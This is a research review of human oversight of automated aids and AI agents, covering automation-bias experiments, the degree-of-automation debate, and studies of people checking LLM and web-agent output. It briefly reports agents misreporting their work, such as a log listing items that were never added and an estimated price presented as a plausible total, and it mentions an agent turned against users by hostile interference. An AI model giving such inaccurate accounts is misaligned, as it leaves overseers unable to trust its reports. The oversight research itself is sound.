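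Li, Wickens and colleagues attribute the danger both to failures that go unnoticed and to those that are hard to recover from. A person might see the arm heading for an obstacle and still lack the time or skill to stop it. A large drop in performance after a failure therefore does not by itself show that people found the failure harder to detect.

### Aids that direct attention

Information acquisition includes deciding what deserves attention, and an aid can misdirect attention even if everything it shows is correct. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had participants search a simulated landscape for military targets, using a display that marked the location of some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected targets elsewhere in the scene.

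The misses here came from a correct cue, so participants did not have to believe anything false to make them. A lack of independent evidence cannot explain the misses, because the unexpected target was in plain view and participants did not look at it. These are omission errors of the kind Skitka described, but they can happen even when the aid is working as designed.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. With reliable support, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. It was slightly worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms, but this was only a marginal trend.

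A controller can check a false alarm by looking at the two aircraft the aid named, but has to keep checking all the others to find a missed conflict. The difference should be greater for someone using an agent, because the controllers could see the aircraft their aid failed to flag, while the agent's user may not see what it missed. The cueing experiments probably understate the problem because they measured how often people miss things in front of them.

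### Limits of the design

In these experiments, the researchers decided who got which aid, usually at random. So if people with one aid do worse than people with another on the same faults, the likely cause is the aid rather than a difference between the people in each group. The comparison with an unaided group in the process-control work is therefore strong evidence that a false diagnosis can mislead people who would otherwise have found the right one.

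The evidence on whether early errors are harder to catch than late ones is much weaker. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same aid and varying where it went wrong. Some people would receive a false diagnosis with a treatment that suited it, while others would receive a correct diagnosis with the wrong treatment. The process-control experiments did not include the second case. The icing experiment changed the display, which affected both what pilots could see and what the aid did for them. Pooled results from such studies suggest that the drawbacks of automation increase when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions, but pooling cannot show whether early errors are harder to catch, because none of the studies made that comparison.

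The experimenters also chose when the aids failed and how often. The icing aids were wrong 30 per cent of the time, while the process-control aid was wrong once in 19 faults. These choices affect how much people trust and check the aids. The experiments can measure how often people catch a given error, but not how often a working system would make it.

Most of the process-control results come from engineering students who had known the system for a few days at most. Manzey and colleagues consider these students reasonably similar to the people who operate such systems. But complacency and loss of skill normally develop over months or years, they point out, so they suspect their experiment understates how much ability people lose. The pilots and air traffic controllers were closer to real users, although they too used unfamiliar aids in a simulator.

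Finally, experimenters have to give participants some way to catch an error, or they can't measure whether participants catch it. The pilots could feel the shaking, the students could open the readings, and the people searching the landscape could see every target. The experiments therefore exclude the information-gathering errors that should be hardest to oversee, such as an undated price list or a hotel missing from the search results.

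## The meta-analysis of stages and levels, and the dispute over it

Researchers call Wickens's pattern, in which more automation brings larger benefits and worse failures, the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). The results supported the effect, and the harm from failures seemed to grow sharply once automation began to select actions. But the evidence for that sharp increase consists of very little data, and it concerns people taking over from a failed machine more than people catching its mistakes.

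### Turning 18 experiments into rankings

Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree, giving manual work a rank of zero. They could rank every pair of conditions because no experiment compared a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a later stage.

They then ranked the results, relying on statistical significance because few of the original reports gave effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. Conditions shared a rank unless they differed significantly. Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

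Suppose an experiment compares three aids. Aid A analyses information, aid B also recommends an action, and aid C also carries it out. The scores here are invented.

| | A | B | C | Significant differences | Ranks of A, B, C (3 is best) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score while the aid works | 80 | 88 | 95 | All three pairs | 1, 2, 3 | +1 |
| Score after the aid stops | 75 | 74 | 60 | C differs from A and from B | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | −0.82 |

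To calculate tau, one takes the aids in pairs and asks whether people did better or worse with the more automated aid:

tau = (pairs where they did better − pairs where they did worse) / √(all pairs × pairs without a tie)

In the first row, people did better with the more automated aid in all three pairs, so tau is 3/√(3 × 3), or +1. In the second row, they did worse in two pairs and tied in one, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

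This method ignores the size of a difference, so tau would still have been −0.82 if C's score after the failure had been 30 instead of 60. Small experiments can also miss real differences, which then count as ties, so the meta-analysts warn that they may have underestimated the effects. They averaged the taus across experiments without weighting them, so an experiment with a handful of people counted as much as one with dozens.

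### The trade-off

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result, with a positive tau in 12 of the 16 experiments, zero in three and negative in one. The drawbacks are less certain. Return-to-manual performance fell with more automation in five of nine experiments, and situation awareness fell in five of 11 but rose in two.

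The meta-analysts used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The p-value was 0.03 for the decline in return-to-manual performance and almost exactly 0.05, the usual threshold, for the decline in situation awareness. Two-tailed tests, which allow for an effect in either direction, would give about 0.06 and 0.10. A one-tailed test is reasonable when theory predicts the direction, but these results would not meet a much stricter standard.

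The meta-analysts found no safe medium degree of automation, contrary to an earlier view in the field that a medium degree gives people most of the benefit and keeps them involved. In their reading, each increase in automation adds some risk to manual performance, and designers have to decide how much to accept.

### From analysing information to selecting actions

The meta-analysts next looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. They found no clear pattern for training, expertise, the number of tasks people did at once or display design. They did find one when they separated automation that helps people assess a situation from automation that selects or carries out actions.

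In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The meta-analysts concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. They attributed this to the generation effect and advised keeping people involved in decisions and actions wherever they might have to take over.

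The results for each experiment provide much less support than the figure of −0.90 suggests:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | +0.71 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Aircraft icing | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Artillery | +0.84 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Supervising several drones | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
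| Process control, by day and by night | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Process control, four groups | +0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

Only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance, and −0.90 is essentially their average. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory, which used the same simulated life-support system and engineering students each time. (The six routine figures average +0.74, not the published +0.68, but that discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.)

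Neither experiment shows that the drop occurs at the boundary. In the four-group experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only the students whose aid had also carried out the actions got worse at controlling the system by hand. The drop therefore came one step later, between selecting an action and implementing it. The other experiment compared only the least and most automated aids, so its results cannot show where the drop occurred. With two aids, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, and −1 means only that one significant difference favoured the less automated aid.

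Much of the overall result also depends on these two experiments. Without them, the average tau for return-to-manual performance shrinks from −0.34 to −0.17, and a one-tailed test on the remaining seven gives a p-value of about 0.14. Removing the strongest results will weaken any average, but a general claim about automation should not depend this much on one simulator.

There is other evidence for the boundary that the meta-analysis hardly used. Wrong recommendations did greater harm in the air-defence, icing and artillery experiments, but this result appears in neither of the columns that record negative effects. Those experiments do have the limits described earlier.

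### Why the averages do not compare early and late errors

Even if the boundary were well supported, it would be a finding about which stages to automate, not about which errors are harder to oversee. The meta-analysts selected experiments that varied the amount of automation rather than the stage where an error arose.

The conditions also differed in more than one stage. As the meta-analysts note, a system that automates a later stage typically automates the earlier ones too. In the process-control experiments, the aid that recommended a repair also supplied the diagnosis. If people do badly after using such an aid, they may have lost track of the decision, the information behind it, or both.

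Return-to-manual performance is a poor measure of oversight for a different reason: it covers only how well people do a task themselves after the automation breaks down. An organiser who books hotels by hand every week might still approve an agent's wrong price without checking it.

The meta-analysts counted silent errors under situation awareness instead. This category included direct tests, such as pausing a simulation and asking people what was happening, as well as omission and commission errors. The meta-analysts reasoned that people who made these errors had not realised the automation was wrong, which is usually fair. When an experiment had several such measures, they merged them into one ranking, so the average of −0.29 cannot show how often people caught an error.

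The four-group experiment's tau of −0.71, for example, cannot come from ranking the three aids alone, so the ranking must have included the students without an aid. Tau is −0.71 if the unaided students did best and the three aided groups tied. The number of students who got the last diagnosis wrong follows the same pattern. If the meta-analysts ranked the groups that way, the figure reflects the effect of having an aid at all, not the effect of its stage. The other two boundary experiments that measured situation awareness had a tau of zero. So there is little sign of a boundary in situation awareness, the measure closest to catching silent errors.

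### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on tasks they had recently learned. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results might not apply to complex work. Four of the experiments had other participants, and one of those used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. The taus for routine performance in the four experiments were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, an average of +0.05, compared with +0.66 for the 12 experiments with students.

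This is a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that the trade-off disappears among experts. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so these two could easily have missed real effects, which the ranking method then recorded as zeros. Only one of the four measured return-to-manual performance. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis.

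Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from long experience with realistic simulators. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists seven experiments from 1997 to 2004, most of them on automation. They then tested the lumberjack effect directly with data from a simulator of a complete nuclear control room. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports that licensed crews had better situation awareness with more automation. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with a failure.

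Eight crews worked by hand and with three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, they spent about half an hour testing a pressure relief system by operating 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to block the flow by closing a second valve. Then a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the same fault important again while the crew was dealing with other problems.

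Wickens and colleagues argue that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the failure was in a valve rather than in the procedure system. More support may well help a crew manage a broken valve if the support system is working. A proper test would need the support system itself to disappear, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition.

They also object to how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various process parameters, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a serious weakness, because a person needs to know the plant's current state to notice that something is wrong with it. However, the meta-analysis itself accepted many kinds of indirect measures, so indirectness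 alone is a weak reason to reject this one.

Wickens and colleagues also point out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how crews perform when the automation fails, and that the experiment could not show a trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. They think the researchers gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, in which operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Those ratings may be an early sign of a problem that had not yet affected performance, or the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar tool.

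In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms and kept their conclusion. They had also added equivalent data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. That makes a large effect on crews like these unlikely. The added data don't address the objection about the valve, because the larger sample still includes only plant faults and no wrong advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation need not make experienced crews worse at handling a plant fault, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a fault in the automation.

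### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve is partly about definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation incidents to argue that the usual definition of automation failure is too narrow. Automation can work as its designers intended and still behave dangerously because a sensor has given it false information, as happened on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. Under the narrow definition, only the sensor failed, but the pilots still had to deal with an aircraft doing the wrong thing.

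A false sensor reading counts here as an early-stage error for the combined system, even if every later stage works perfectly. Experiments have rarely tested such failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two that used failures arising from the interaction between automation and the systems it depends on, a category that includes false sensor readings. Most of the others examined unexpected changes in the automation's behavior or situations where the driver had to take over.

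How researchers define a failure can change the apparent result. If they count only sudden breakdowns, they learn mainly about manual skill, but if they count any fault the crew has to handle, they include cases where the automation is helping. Neither definition isolates the case that matters most for early-stage errors, in which automation works correctly on false information and passes the result to a person.

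### Later tests and accident records

Later experiments have given mixed results. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested people on a simulated air traffic control task with one of two degrees of help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict and participants had to prevent it themselves, those with less automation did so faster. This supports the lumberjack effect. However, participants may have had to notice the conflict as well as resolve it, and response time combines the two, so the result does not show which one the extra automation slowed.

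The submarine experiment described earlier gave less support, since the higher degree of automation did not reduce situation awareness any further. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal operation. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But a disruption to the work is not a failure of the automation, so this result is open to the same objection as the nuclear one.

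Wickens and colleagues point to accident records showing that experienced operators do lose track of automation outside the laboratory. Gawron compiled 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. By one classification, 58 per cent involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness, and 8 per cent involved false inputs that made the automation behave wrongly.

These records show that the danger is real, but they cannot show a trade-off because they leave out flights on which the automation prevented an accident or a crew caught the error in time. The 8 per cent comes from a small collection of cases already known to be related to automation, so it does not show that information errors are rare or easy to catch.

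### Levels of automation as a basis for prediction

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that any ranking of automation can predict how people will perform in complex work. This broader criticism does not depend on the nuclear experiment. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to divide tasks between people and machines by comparing what each does well. Such methods need large amounts of performance data that match the conditions of a new design, and those data have never existed. Adding levels to the rankings would only increase the data required.

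Some practitioners have given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written rigid hierarchies of automation into their policies. The airlines learned from experience that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful for designing drilling systems, and nobody did.

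Car makers and regulators do use levels, which are set out in a driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE. But that standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect the driving task. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that focusing on levels leads designers to neglect other questions, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and which crew member should communicate with it.

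Kaber accepts that the predictions are imprecise but defends levels as a convenient tool that researchers should not discard without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that convenience does not justify using a poor predictor to design safety-critical systems. That objection is sound, but they allow that the rankings may give valid predictions for simple work, and a few null results among experts cannot rule out that the predictions also tend to hold in complex work. Wickens and colleagues consider that question open.

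The criticism applies to using the degree of automation as a predictor, and much less to using the four stages to describe where an error arose. One can say that an agent misread a price during information acquisition without assuming that an error at a later stage would have been more dangerous.

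## Experiments in which a language model gathered or reported wrong information

In the older experiments, people could check an aid against gauges, maps or flow readings. Someone who relies on a language model often has only what the model reports, unless they search for themselves. Several recent experiments put people in this position. Where the researchers counted, participants accepted about half or more of the wrong answers. None of these experiments compared wrong information with wrong choices of action under otherwise equal conditions, so they show how often people miss errors in information but not whether people would catch more errors in the choice of action.

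### Comparing cars with a search tool

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 online workers to choose SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two models had more cargo space for its length, so every task had a right answer. Some used an ordinary search engine that returned links, while 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose and cited no sources.

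In the first four tasks, people with the language model chose correctly 95 per cent of the time and people with the search engine 92 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The language model also halved the time per task, from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. The fifth task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the language model tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy fell to 47 per cent with the language model but was 93 per cent with the search engine.

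The tool's answer depended on how people worded the question, so not everyone got the wrong figure. All 24 people who received accurate answers chose the right vehicle, and all 27 who received wrong answers chose the wrong one. None of these 27 caught the error or went back to ask about a particular vehicle or measurement after seeing it. With only 27 people, the true rate of catching the error could still be as high as about 13 per cent.

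Some people avoided the error without detecting it. All 11 who made four or more queries received accurate answers. Among those who made only one query, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it.

This was an early-stage error, because the tool supplied a false measurement that people then used correctly to compare the vehicles. The result fits the argument that people need independent evidence to catch such errors. However, the people with the search engine could see several sources and also had to put the information together themselves, and the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

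The two groups rated their tools similarly for reliability, but the group using the language model enjoyed the experience more (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model may well get the 4Runner right. A more accurate model would change how often people encounter such errors more than how they respond to them, and people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

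### Highlighting doubtful figures

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a colour-coded warning on 120 workers. The workers used GPT-3, an older model that made available the probability it assigned to each piece of text it produced. The researchers coloured a measurement in the model's answers red if its probability was 50 per cent or less and green if it was higher. One group of workers saw both colours, another saw only the red and a third saw plain text.

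On the task where the model tended to err, 26 per cent of the people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red highlighting and 58 per cent of those who saw both colours. People with highlighting did better largely because they checked more. Of the 19 people with plain text who began by asking for the whole comparison, only 2 asked a useful follow-up question. Among people with highlighting who began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong.

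The researchers made checking unusually useful. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the final task, so repeating that query would return the right figure. They also designed the task so that the model would usually have assigned the wrong figure a low probability.

This kind of warning would probably fail if the agent used last year's price list for the Park. The agent copies $95 exactly from the page, so it may well assign the figure a high probability, and if asked again it could return to the same page. Highlighting should therefore work better for figures a model has made up than for figures it has copied from a bad source.

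### Working alongside a web-browsing agent

An agent can take dozens of steps before anyone reads the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

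In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The researchers judged the final results after participants had a chance to intervene, and excluded attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 1 of 9 | The agent's log listed three items added, but the basket held two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section of the page |
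| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

The pizza order went wrong at a late stage, when a participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read a false report in the log and believed it, but checking the basket would have exposed the error. The tuna error arose in information acquisition. The heading of the appetiser section was visible on the page, but the finished list gave no sign that recipes were missing.

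The aquarium task shows that noticing an error may not be enough to correct it. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead, which produced a plausible total. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

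The tasks differed in difficulty, and the table's counts combine how often the agent erred with how often the participant failed to correct it, so the table isn't evidence that early errors are harder to catch than late ones. The participants' comments and behavior are more informative. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

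### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter versions by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation version explained the answer in a paragraph, with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification set out what a correct answer required, ticked the requirements the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

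Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also answer that they had too little information to tell, and the researchers counted that answer as correct for some tasks. They could still read the full trace alongside each summary.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
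| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each design had its own set of tasks, so the Specification may have had errors that were easier to spot. People spent longer with the Specification and consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation version. Some of its advantage may come from that extra work, which several participants disliked. They complained that the Specification separated the facts from the course of the search.

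### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and concluded that the answer was correct. Others said that the evidence on the screen appeared to cover everything they would have looked for.

A sensible plan rules out some errors. One participant caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never checked, as the task required, whether the author of a review had a child. But an agent can still carry out a step of a sound plan badly. The plan "Open the recipe site, find the appetisers, select those with tuna" would read the same whether or not the agent scrolled down the page.

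A sensible plan may be only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent follows a sensible plan in 95 per cent of the runs that end in a right answer and 90 per cent of those that end in a wrong one. Someone who initially gives the answer a 50 per cent chance of being right should raise that to only about 51 per cent after seeing a sensible plan. Participants seem to have raised their estimates much more. They were judging whether they would have done the task the same way, which is easier than checking whether each step had worked.

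A similar problem arises when people check whatever is easiest to check. In the third study, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. An organiser who only recalculated the tax on the Park's old price would likewise miss that the price was out of date.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification with the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked those that remained unknown, and a red cross marked those that the evidence contradicted.

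Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The agent ran on GPT-5, whereas the second study had used the older GPT-4o.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that one can compare results measured in different units. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary display and 229.6 with the new one. The pooled standard deviation was 61.7 seconds and the correction was about 0.97, so

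*g* = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

The minus sign means the new display was faster. The 95 per cent confidence interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, so the time saving could be due to chance.

The effect on accuracy was only 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The published averages make it possible to work out the number of judgements behind it:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
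|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence in right answers they accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent only because they rejected two fewer right answers. Many participants used the browser to carry out the task themselves, which may have concealed a difference between the displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, where participants might therefore catch fewer than 13 of 24 wrong answers.

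Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose by 1.18 points with the new display, a *g* of 0.85. The interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. With the ordinary display, participants were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. Doubt may lead a person to look again or ask a colleague, and the new display seems to have removed some of it where it was justified.

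Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, which made the agent's claims easier to read but didn't independently check them. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display still showed a tick.

### Sources the agent never opened

Each of the 12 participants in the third study thought the agent had not searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. Some wondered whether it had missed more reliable sources, and four said they would still want a search engine to check for missing information. One said they could check only particular facts and were "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search."

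A trace can link to every page the agent opened, but it has no step, screenshot or quotation from a page the agent didn't open. The display could list search results that the agent passed over, which would help if the Canal had been among them. If the search never returned the Canal, the system would have to find the hotel itself before it could tell the organiser what was missing. A list of everything the agent could have read would be far too long to be useful.

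Citations can make this worse by directing the overseer to the sources the agent used. A participant in the second study pointed out that people can then check those sources but not the others on the web.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose partial remedies. Their last display separated information the agent had looked for and failed to find from information that contradicted a requirement. This would have shown that the youth price was missing, provided the agent reported that it had not found one. Listing assumptions also reminds people of alternatives, such as prices for residents. The researchers also suggest summarising unsuccessful searches and having the agent try several routes to see whether the answers differ. A second route could find the Canal, but only if it used different search terms or a different website.

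### Doctors reviewing a model's work

Experts can miss errors in a model's output even though they can compare it with what they already know. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

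At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, yet epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that they sent only 35 to 45 per cent of these drafts entirely unedited. Some physicians therefore edited a draft without correcting its error. Similarly, the process-control students opened the right readings without taking them in. After the simulation, 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The simulation had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show whether the drafts led to more errors than the physicians would have made themselves.

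*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. The other half received unaltered advice, and this trial too had no group working without AI. The physicians given the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent.

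These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases with unaltered advice. The adjusted difference for the leading diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points, or about 37 points in the three cases with altered advice if all of the difference came from them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

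The false recommendations were errors of information analysis. The physicians could check them against the case descriptions but, like participants in the process-control experiments, did not always catch a wrong diagnosis. The trial is better evidence of harm than the study of draft replies because physicians were randomly assigned to receive the altered advice.

Showing physicians the model's reasoning may not solve the problem either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered once alone, again after seeing a model's diagnosis, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with odds ratios of 46 and 54 and confidence intervals extending into the thousands.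 An unchanged answer may also mean that a physician sensibly ignored the model, and physicians tended to rate biased output lower.

Evidence from clinical notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was at the appointment can compare the draft with their own memory, which is evidence the software didn't supply. The review warns that omissions may still be particularly hard to spot.

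### Errors that leave trust intact

People value a model less when they see it fail more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then asked how much each person would pay to use the tool for a chance to earn 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

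The researchers in that experiment showed people both the intended diagram and the result, so nobody had to detect the failures. A person who never discovers that a cargo measurement was wrong doesn't have that evidence of failure as a reason to trust the tool less. This may be why people using GPT-3.5 rated its reliability as highly as others rated the search engine's, even though more than half of the GPT-3.5 users had just received a wrong answer. Likewise, an organiser who overpays by $920 for the Park and never learns the Canal's price would have no reason to check the next booking more carefully.

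People may not know which information came from a model. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that emphasised either the benefits or the harms of a topic. About 20 per cent of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether their results page had included an AI summary. The label was in fairly small type, so a clearer one might have helped. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), participants also often failed to notice when hostile interference had turned an agent against them.

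## Experiments on approving an agent's plans, actions and finished work

An overseer can check an agent's plan before it starts, approve its actions while it works or inspect the result afterwards. Researchers have tested all three, and in each case people missed many errors, including bad choices that they had enough information to catch. Whether people caught an error seems to have depended at least as much on how visible it was as on whether it came from the agent's information gathering or its choice of action.

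### Editing plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human checks before and during an agent's work. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into one action in a simulated service such as a bank or an airline. The 248 participants were split into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action. Everyone did the same six tasks and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

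| What participants could change | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 3.7 | 56% |

Letting people edit the plan made it slightly worse on average. The differences in correct results could be due to chance, but the averages combine tasks where involvement helped with tasks where it hurt.

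Three of the six plans were already correct, and editing lowered the quality of all three. In the alarm-setting task, one of these three, the groups that could not edit the plan got 95 and 89 per cent of results right, while those that could edit it got 75 and 82 per cent. Editing helped with a currency task, in which the plan had put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed the second transaction unless someone split the step. Editing raised the share of correct results in this task from zero to only 10 to 13 per cent.

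Approving actions helped most in a task about a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose the first itinerary it had generated when only the second met the request. This was a late-stage error, because the agent already had a suitable itinerary and the request gave grounds for rejecting the first one. Only 22 to 23 per cent of people who could correct the agent's actions got the right result, though this was more than the 3 to 6 per cent of those who could not.

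He and colleagues also measured whether people trusted correct plans and results and distrusted flawed ones. Neither kind of involvement made people better at this. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each of the three flawed ones. One participant who could edit the plans reported mostly leaving them alone because "they looked fine". Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

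One flawed plan contained something close to an information-gathering error. The user had given only the last five digits of a credit card, and the plan had no step for finding the full number. Participants who could edit this plan did not improve it on average. He and colleagues explain that the agent could not complete the task properly without the full number, yet they scored 78 per cent of the fully automatic attempts as correct. The omission's effect on results is therefore unclear, and it can't be compared fairly with the bad choice of itinerary.

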